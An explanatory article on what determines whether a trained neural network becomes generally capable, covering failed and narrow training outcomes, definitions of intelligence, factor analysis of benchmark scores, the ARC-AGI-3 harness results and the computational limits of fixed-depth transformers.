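# What decides whether a trained neural network becomes generally capable

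## What is the difference between a generally capable network and one that has only been trained?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses a long series of simple arithmetical steps to turn an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which training changes little by little until the outputs fit a set of examples. Only some training runs produce a generally capable network, meaning one that can do, or quickly learn, many kinds of task beyond those it trained on. Others produce a network that can only reproduce its examples, or one that plays a single game superbly and can do nothing else, and some produce nothing useful. No accepted theory lets an engineer predict which result a run will produce.

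### How training works

Engineers arrange the arithmetic in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats the whole stack as one function f_θ, where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers together. The loss, L(θ), is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Gradient descent is the usual method of lowering it. The computer works out the gradient, which gives for each weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and then moves every weight a small step η in the direction that reduces the loss:

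θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

A run repeats this step thousands or millions of times. Held-out data, or test data, are examples that engineers keep out of training to check how well the network does on new cases.

The first and largest stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the network usually learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting base model may be capable of in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. In reinforcement learning, the network acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that brought reward more likely.

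### Four ways a training run can end

The loss may never fall during training, and the standard example is parity. The input is a string of bits, and the correct answer is 1 if some hidden subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Any two different subsets give matching answers on exactly half of all strings, so a guess that gets most of the subset right still predicts no better than chance. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves that at any fixed setting of the weights the gradient is, with high probability, almost the same whichever subset is the true one. Following the gradient therefore brings the network no closer to the target, and making the network deeper or wider does not help. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) reports that in the 2017 experiments the network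 did no better than random guessing once the strings reached 30 bits, which allows over a billion possible subsets. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the 2017 result does not prove that gradient descent can never learn parity. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the 2017 result to a much wider family of targets but makes an exception for carefully tuned distributions of inputs.

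A network may also reach zero training loss with a memorising solution, in which the weights store the answers to the training examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) produced such networks on purpose by training them on photographs with random labels. The networks learned the labels but did no better than chance on new photographs.

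A narrow solution is a rule that works for one kind of task but does not carry over to others. One example is OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to play the video game Dota 2. According to Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, it beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play, but only in a restricted version of the game with 16 characters out of more than 100. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

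Large language models are the best candidates for a general solution, meaning a procedure that also works on new tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3, presented in 2020, was trained only to predict text. But when a user showed it a few examples of another task, such as translating or unscrambling words, it often answered correctly without any change to its weights. Freeborn notes that people who credit such systems with understanding rely on this kind of success as evidence. He thinks deep learning systems do understand things, in fragments.

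Training is unproductive, or "churning", when it uses computing power and changes the weights without adding general capability. This includes runs in which the loss never falls, runs that memorise and runs that end in a narrow solution. A narrow solution can still be useful. A program that beats professionals at Dota 2 is a success if that was the goal, and Chollet accepts this for task-specific systems in general.

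Generality is a matter of degree. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares two newcomers to a town. One memorises the route to each shop she needs, and the other studies the map. The first may well be faster on her usual errands, but she will struggle when she has to go somewhere new. The same page ranks AlphaGo, the program that conquered the board game Go, as more general than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, because the algorithms behind AlphaGo could also learn chess. That is a fair comparison of the methods, but a general training method can still produce narrow networks, such as one whose weights play Go but not chess.

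### Two definitions of general intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence by success across many environments. They picture an agent that acts, observes and receives rewards, a mould that fits almost any task. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The intelligence of an agent π is

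Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one small term in the sum and it gets little reward in other environments. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions brought which rewards scores higher, because it can exploit some regularity in many environments.

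No one can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward. The weighting rests on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the breadth of the definition but rejects this weighting.

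Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills across a stated range of tasks, allowing for how much those tasks differ from what it has already met. High skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by adding built-in knowledge or data. For example, a table could store a dense sample of the situations in a video game, each with a suitable action, and respond to a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, the table could master any video game, but its ability to generalise would not improve, because the rule for "nearest" fixed it at the start. In 2019 Chollet thought the deep learning of the time was conceptually close to such a table, though he allowed that later work might show otherwise.

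The two definitions give different results for a large enough lookup table. Legg and Hutter consider an absurdly big table of precomputed answers for a huge range of environments, and accept that it would be intelligent because they do not care how it performs well, only that it does. By Chollet's measure the same table scores near the bottom, since its makers put in all its skill and it can gain more only through more entries. Nobody could build such a table, but Agent57, a reinforcement learning program, is a milder case that exists. It was the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari collection, and according to Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, it needed nearly 80 billion frames of experience, or about 42 years of play at sixty frames a second. Kapturowski and colleagues then cut the experience needed to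 pass the human benchmark by a factor of 200, which is a large gain by Chollet's measure but does not increase the number of games on which the benchmark is beaten.

The contrast is not entirely clear, because V counts reward from the agent's first action, so a slow learner misses reward while it learns. Legg and Hutter say that their measure tests how quickly an agent learns from data. Agent57 avoids this loss only if the counting starts after its training.

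Chollet's definition is also complicated to apply to a finished network, because he treats the training procedure as the intelligent system and the network it produces, with its weights frozen, as only a "skill program". However, a frozen language model can acquire a skill from its input through in-context learning, so we can also ask how efficiently the frozen network learns. The definition of general capability as the ability to do or quickly learn many kinds of task takes "do" from Legg and Hutter and "quickly learn" from Chollet.

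Legg and Hutter also disagree with Chollet about scope. They want one absolute scale for all machines and animals, whereas he holds that a measure is only meaningful relative to the range of human tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that his approach may measure only aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle.

### Why a low training loss settles so little

Neither definition involves the loss, and the random-label experiment shows why an engineer cannot judge general capability from it. Zhang and colleagues trained the same networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random labels, without retuning the training settings. They had expected training on random labels to stall or at least slow down badly, because such labels leave nothing to learn. The percentages below come from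 runs without the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation.

| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 100.0 | 99.82 | 76.07 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 10.48 |
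| Plain network, one hidden layer | 100.0 | 99.34 | 50.51 | 10.61 |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent. The two Inception runs ended with the same training accuracy, and the random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. The result also held at a larger scale on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, where a bigger network fitted 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels.

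*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that this result rules out one possible explanation for good performance on new photographs, which is that these networks, despite their many weights, can in effect represent only simple rules. A network limited to simple rules would have failed to fit random labels, and its training error would have stayed high. An inability to memorise is therefore not what steers a network towards a rule when the labels are true.

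Testing on held-out photographs can identify the runs that only memorised, but distinguishing a narrow solution from a general one requires tasks of a different kind. The Inception network that scores 85.75 per cent on held-out photographs can only sort pictures into ten classes. A network can also combine these outcomes. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks learned the remaining regularity and memorised the noise as well, and test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

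In *Memorization in image classification* (October 2026), Attri and Guth tested whether networks that memorise the same random labels learn the same function. They trained 20 networks from different random starting weights on the true labels of CIFAR-10, another 20 on one fixed set of random labels, and 20 more on images of random pixels. They then measured how much the predictions differed within each group. The networks trained on true labels largely agreed on both the training images and new ones. Those trained on random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training images but disagreed about new images, and they disagreed more as each became more confident. Their predictions for an unseen image were spread evenly over the ten classes.

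True labels seem to determine what a network does beyond its examples, while with random labels this seems to depend on its random starting weights. The result also counts against picturing a memorising network as Chollet's table with one shared rule for "nearest", since 20 such tables would have agreed. The evidence comes from small networks and one image collection, and Attri and Guth leave open whether it extends to the facts that language models memorise. Agreement is also weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks that had all learned the same shortcut would agree with one another and still be narrow.

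### What could make the difference

The failed cases failed for different reasons, which suggest five questions to ask about any training run. First, can the network express a general solution, meaning that some setting of its weights carries one out? Second, can training find that setting? Weights that compute parity exist, but gradient descent gets almost no guidance towards them. Third, will training lead to the general solution rather than others that fit the examples equally well? Zhang and colleagues' networks had room to memorise the true labels, but they learned something that worked on new photographs. Fourth, does the data require a general solution? Random labels contain no rule to find, and a version of Dota 2 with 16 characters can be won without any skill that carries over to other tasks. Fifth, are there enough weights, data and computing power? Scale alone is not enough, since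 OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play without becoming generally capable.

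## How can general capability be measured?

No one can compute Legg and Hutter's formula, so researchers test trained networks with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A single benchmark measures one skill. To measure general capability, researchers either look for a pattern across many benchmarks or give the network tasks that are unlikely to have appeared in its training.

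### Finding a common factor in test scores

Psychologists have long had the same problem measuring general ability in people. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single "general intelligence", or g, explained the pattern. Factor analysis, which grew out of this idea, is a method for finding a small number of hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one rises in exact proportion as the other falls.

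Here is an invented example with five models and three tests.

| Model | Arithmetic | Translation | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7. The simplest factor model writes the score of model i on test j, after putting all the tests on a common scale, as

z_ij = λ_j g_i + e_ij

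Here g_i is the model's level on the general factor, λ_j is the test's loading (how strongly the test depends on that factor), and e_ij covers everything else. If the e_ij terms are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Each loading in the example is therefore the square root of 0.7, or about 0.84.

A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the variation among the models as possible. When k tests all correlate at r, this first component captures a share (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variation, which is 80 per cent here. Three unrelated tests would still give 33 per cent, so the share has to be interpreted together with the number of tests. In the example the first component is the average score, which is 40 for A, B and C, 60 for D and 70 for E. The other 20 per cent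 consists of the differences among A, B and C, each of which is best at a different test.

### The evidence for one factor

Real language models show a similar pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They found one factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, which means, after squaring the loading, that the factor accounts for at least 58 per cent of the variance on each benchmark.

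Ilić and Gignac (2024), cited in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), had already found a general factor that explained about 66 per cent of the variance among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. In human testing the usual figure is 40 to 60 per cent. Ilić and Gignac cautiously preferred to call the factor general achievement, which is closer to accumulated knowledge than to the ability to solve new problems.

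Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

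The factor is smaller in some collections. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a first component that explains about half the variance in scores on benchmarks created since 2023, with many missing scores estimated. It also reports a second component, only just larger than chance would produce. Models high on this component do well at operating computers and at office tasks but relatively badly at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. Epoch AI's analyst took this as a sign of Anthropic's priorities, since the company has concentrated on coding and multi-step tasks.

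### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns the common factor into a single score for each model. Many models have no test results in common, because developers stop reporting benchmarks that have become too easy. Epoch AI therefore uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare pupils who had sat papers of different difficulty. If one model scores 90 per cent on an old test and 20 per cent on a new one, the new test must be harder. A second model that scores 60 per cent on the new test is then probably more capable than a third that scores 60 per cent on the old one, even though those two have no test in common. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index links 41 benchmarks in this way.

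Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the original ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model needs about 35 more index points to raise its expected score from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

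A statistical program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and produces a range of plausible values for each. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent, because scores near the extremes provide little information. The calculation does not use release date, developer or computing power. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

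The formula gives each model only one capability number, so the index assumes a general factor and cannot detect a second. The close match between predicted and actual scores somewhat supports this assumption. But Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field, and its *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for particular fields. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also uses the scores to forecast progress.

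### A common factor without a common ability

Suppose D and E in the invented table are newer than the other three models. If we look only at A, B and C, every correlation falls from 0.7 to −0.5. The whole general factor came from the gap between newer and older models, and would have appeared even if developers had improved each skill separately. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. Two benchmarks that both include models from 2019 to 2025 will rank them in similar orders, because 2025 models score higher than 2019 models on almost any test.

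Krakauer tried to remove the effect of steady improvement over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, of which 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90 per cent of the variance. For each benchmark, he then fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and kept only how far each model fell above or below it. The share fell to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks remained positive, with an average of 0.71. Improvement over time therefore inflates the factor but does not explain most of it.

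Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening as developers specialise. On the same five benchmarks, its share was 92 per cent among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 per cent among seven from April to September 2024. This evidence is weaker, partly because the samples are tiny. The earlier period is also about twice as long, so it includes more of the improvement over time that raises correlations. In addition, the average score rose from 59 to 80 per cent, which left the later models less room to differ on the easier tests. Krakauer shuffled the scores to see how large a component chance alone would produce. In every sample he could test, only one component was larger than that.

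Krakauer also reports that most correlations turn negative once he subtracts the general factor, with an average of −0.24, and infers that improving at one skill makes a model worse at another. But the subtraction would produce negative correlations even without such a trade-off, because a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. In the invented table, subtracting each model's average leaves a correlation of −0.5 between every pair of tests. For k tests with equal weight and equal leftover variation, the average correlation is −1/(k − 1), which for five tests is −0.25, almost exactly his figure. The average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, although the pattern among particular pairs could be. In his data, competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate science after the subtraction, as does school arithmetic with coding.

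The factor may also come from model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) asks whether the factors researchers extract measure the abilities they name. Ordinary factor analysis of results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, produced a dominant factor that seemed to stand in for the number of weights. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and those capabilities, together with measurement error, determine the scores. This model fitted the data better for its complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than an existing method that combines principal components with the known effects of scale.

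Kearns's result shows that a dominant factor is not enough to establish a general ability when the models differ greatly in size. Krakauer's correction for release date does not solve this problem, and he had the number of weights for only 13 of his 39 models. Kearns's result does not show that large models lack a general ability, however, since greater size could itself produce one.

Even a factor that remained after both corrections would describe differences between models, and could arise without any general mechanism inside them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised this objection to Spearman in 1916. If each test draws on a random three-quarters of a large pool of small, unrelated skills, any two tests will share many skills, and their scores will correlate at about 0.75 even though no single skill is general.

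The choice of benchmarks also matters, because people build benchmarks for skills they care about and developers work to improve the scores. Epoch AI's analyst describes two worlds that would produce much the same data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. He regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world and heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence, though such training might also improve performance on other tasks.

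Less familiar tests vary in how closely they follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a pattern of shapes, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks, but scores on the picture version of the pattern test correlated with that benchmark average at only 0.09. In the box search, GPT-5 scored 0.631 from images alone and 0.989 when it also had a text description. A set of benchmarks with more picture puzzles might well have given a weaker general factor.

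### Tests of unfamiliar tasks

Epoch AI's analyst suggests finding a benchmark that tests something unusual that models have not trained on, and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what data a model was trained on. One way around this is to invent new tasks, as Chollet did in 2019 with the first ARC puzzles. ARC Prize, which now runs the series, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026.

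ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games played on a grid. A player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out what each action does, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. The games require only basic ideas such as objects and movement. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that they therefore isolate abstract reasoning. A model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so it can learn about a game only in context.

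The score depends on how many actions a player needs, so it measures learning from little experience, as Chollet's definition of intelligence requires. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public played the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. People can solve every game, but an individual player often falls short. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent by the same scoring method.

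The scores below are for games that ARC Prize does not publish. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and manages the record of what has happened so far.

| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7 |
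| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |

The March figure comes from the April 2026 revision of ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark. The original version gave a best score of 0.37 per cent, for a different model. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that Opus 5 completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten. Astra, with the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Newer models have since appeared, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* puts Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of another composite ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. A model's rank on that index does not show how well it learns an unfamiliar game.

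### Is the network general, or the whole system?

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, because the two models played under different conditions. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

The harnesses differ in what they carry forward from one action to the next. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses a long history into a summary. OpenAI had already tested both features on GPT-5.6 Sol, after noticing that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each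 turn. With both features, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced one-sixth as much output.

ARC Prize defends a common harness as the fair way to compare developers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The article also reports a dispute over whether the official test ran OpenAI's model through an older interface with fewer features than Claude's. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, but believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games with the Standard one.

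Astra's weights were the same in both tests, so the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent cannot come from a difference in training. The adapter preserves what the network has already worked out, but the network still has to discover each game's rules and a strategy for winning. The higher score is therefore good evidence that Astra's weights contain a procedure for learning new games of this kind. The lower score suggests that the procedure is fragile, since it works much less well when the network has to choose what to write down. Extra reasoning did not make up for the missing memory, since Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the adapter with reasoning switched off, well above its best result on the Standard harness.

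Tools make it even harder to separate the model's ability from that of the system around it. In another setup, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code and wrote its own maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such help. Krakauer would go further and attribute intelligence to the combination of individual and tools, in people as well as machines. That makes sense for judging what a system can do, but researchers need to hold the tools and memory constant to find out what training put into the weights.

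### Combining the measures

Neither kind of measure is enough on its own. A network trained separately for each of the 41 benchmarks in Epoch AI's index would score high on the index but might fail at an unfamiliar game. A network trained on thousands of puzzle games might master ARC-AGI-3 and be unable to translate a sentence. Keeping the test games unpublished does not rule this out, because the public games reveal the format and a developer could train on many imitations of them. ARC Prize itself says that Astra's result is not proof of general intelligence, and that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

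A more demanding test would compare models of similar age and size, under the same harness, on several unrelated kinds of new task. If the models that learned one kind of task quickly also learned the others quickly and scored well on the index, separate training for each skill would be a much less likely explanation. Thomson's objection would remain, because many overlapping skills could produce the same scores as one general mechanism, and only examining the networks' internal workings could distinguish them.

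## Can the network express a general procedure, and can training find it?

Some tasks need more steps of computation than a network can take, whatever its weights. For other tasks the right weights exist, but gradient descent has almost no chance of finding them.

### How many steps a transformer can take

Most large language models use a design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. In every layer, a mechanism called attention combines each token's numbers with information from earlier tokens, and a small network then processes the result. A layer processes all the tokens at the same time, which makes training fast on modern chips, but the layers must run one after another. A transformer with 32 layers therefore does 32 rounds of computation before it produces its next token, whether the input is ten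 tokens long or ten thousand.

Some tasks seem to need more rounds as the input grows. One example is finding the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of shuffles, each an instruction to rearrange the cups. The sequence of the shuffles matters, so counting how often each one appears is not enough. Swapping the first two cups and then the second and third turns ABC into BCA, while the same swaps in reverse turn ABC into CAB. A person would track the order of the cups and update it after each shuffle, which takes as many consecutive steps as there are shuffles.

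Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, explain why this is a problem for transformers. A transformer of fixed depth can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰. A function belongs to TC⁰ if circuits with a fixed number of layers can compute it, where each gate may check whether enough of its inputs are on, and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. Composing five-object shuffles is one of the hardest problems in a larger class, NC¹, whose circuits may grow deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. If the two classes differ, no single transformer of fixed depth can compose shuffle lists of every length. Computer scientists generally expect that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The link between transformers and TC⁰ also depends on how precisely the network stores its numbers. *Transformers in Uniform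 TC⁰* (2024) gives further support for the link under other assumptions about precision.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) shows that a network can't get most lists of shuffles right and fail only on a few awkward ones. Any list can be disguised as a random one. Between each pair of neighbouring shuffles, insert a random shuffle and then its reverse, and merge each inserted shuffle with the original one next to it. Every shuffle on the new list looks random, but the list as a whole has the same effect as the old one, apart from a known change at each end. A network that could handle random lists could therefore handle any list, so a typical list is about as hard as the hardest.

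*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks tracking tasks by what a computer program does to its variables. The easiest tasks set each variable once. Harder ones overwrite a variable or add to its current value, and the hardest swap variables freely. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, an idealised transformer can manage the first three kinds at every length but not free swapping, which includes the five-cup problem. The number of objects matters too, because with four cups or fewer the problem falls into an easier class.

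All of this concerns inputs of unlimited length, but real inputs are limited. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that for an input of n symbols a transformer needs at most 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 29 layers for 64 shuffles and 77 for 262,144. So few layers are enough because the transformer combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs. One round turns 64 shuffles into 32, the next leaves 16, and after six rounds one shuffle remains, with the same effect as the whole list.

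They also tested whether training finds such solutions. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 five-object shuffles, and recorded how far into a list the best run at each depth was still at least 95 per cent accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 extra layers, close to the 4 in the formula. Widening the network, so that it kept more numbers for each token, was a poor substitute for adding depth on this kind of task. In six-layer networks, doubling the width added only about seven shuffles. By their fitted lines, a 24-layer network manages about 310 shuffles, and a six-layer network would need hundreds of trillions of numbers per token to match it, though that width is far outside the range they tested.

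### Written steps and repeated layers

A transformer can get around the limit by writing down intermediate results. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so its layers run again on an input that includes the earlier result. On the cup problem, it can write the current order after each shuffle, and then it only has to apply the next shuffle to that order. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* explains that this works in general because a circuit of constant depth can compute the next state of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, from its current state. With enough written steps, a shallow network could therefore follow any program one step at a time.

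Merrill and Sabharwal show that if the number of written steps grows only as fast as log n, the transformer still cannot do anything outside TC⁰. They also construct a transformer that composes shuffle lists of any length, without any change to its weights, by running the same block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and then nine more layers. A list of 1,024 shuffles takes ten repeats, whereas writing down every intermediate order takes over a thousand steps. If another widely held conjecture is true, repeating layers this way still could not solve some problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit.

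Recurrent networks avoid the limit in a different way. They update a fixed-size memory after reading each token, so a longer input gets more steps. One modern version, Gated DeltaNet, can in theory track any system with a finite number of states over an input of any length, if its updates can reverse the sign of what is in memory.

Training does not always find a procedure that a network can express. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* describes networks with 275 million weights trained on lists of 8 to 256 variable updates and tested on lists of up to 64,000. On free swapping, the transformers did not fully master even the lengths they trained on. The more expressive Gated DeltaNet mastered those lengths but stayed accurate only up to about ten times the training length, although some setting of its weights would work at every length. Two networks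 with 7 billion weights, trained on ordinary text and not on this task, scored no better than chance at any length, even though one of them combined attention with Gated DeltaNet layers and could in theory express the solution.

The same tests included four commercial models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. All four did well when variables only received new values. When updates added to a variable or swapped values, their accuracy fell to chance on inputs between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens long. An idealised transformer can express the adding task at any length, so the theoretical limit cannot fully explain these failures. The models evidently have not learned a reliable tracking procedure, or do not apply it for long enough.

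### The Tiny Recursive Model

A small network can gain a lot from repeated layers without becoming general. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presents the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only two layers and about 7 million weights. The model keeps the question, its current answer, and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. In each round, it updates the notes six times and then uses them to revise the answer. Three rounds of these seven updates, each using both layers, make 42 passes through a layer. The model can repeat all three rounds up to 16 times to improve its answer.

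She tested it on hard Sudokus, large mazes, and the first two sets of ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver must work out a rule from two or three pairs of coloured grids. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The ARC-AGI scores are for the public evaluation sets. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is an earlier, more complicated recursive design.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
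|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, no recursion | 27 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| Tiny Recursive Model, with attention | 7 | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Tiny Recursive Model, without attention | 5 (Sudoku), 19 (others) | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

In the same comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger language model, scored 37.0 and 4.9 per cent on the two ARC-AGI sets, though xAI's Grok 4 scored 66.7 and 16.0 per cent. The work won first place among that year's papers in the ARC Prize competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

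Extra passes through the same layers helped. Accuracy on Sudoku rose from 81.9 to 87.4 per cent when the number of passes per cycle increased from 20 to 42, although it fell to 84.2 per cent at 72. Using four separate layers instead of two, with about the same total number of passes, lowered accuracy to 79.5 per cent. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network overfitted its thousand training puzzles, but says she has no theory of why recursion does so much better than a larger network.

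The result is still narrow, because each type of puzzle has its own trained network. The version without attention is the best on Sudoku but cannot solve a single maze. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) notes that this approach trains from scratch on the competition's own tasks. Each ARC-AGI puzzle also gets its own set of trained numbers, which identify it to the network, so the network needs further training before it can attempt a new puzzle. A language model, by contrast, can try a new puzzle as soon as it appears in the input. The tiny network therefore shows that recurrence can make good use of very few weights, but offers little evidence that recurrence produces the ability to learn many kinds of task.

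### How much the design matters

Several designs can express useful language skills, but the choice among them affects how much computing power training needs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading recurrent design before transformers replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss on text and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, so the transformer's advantage grew as the target became harder.

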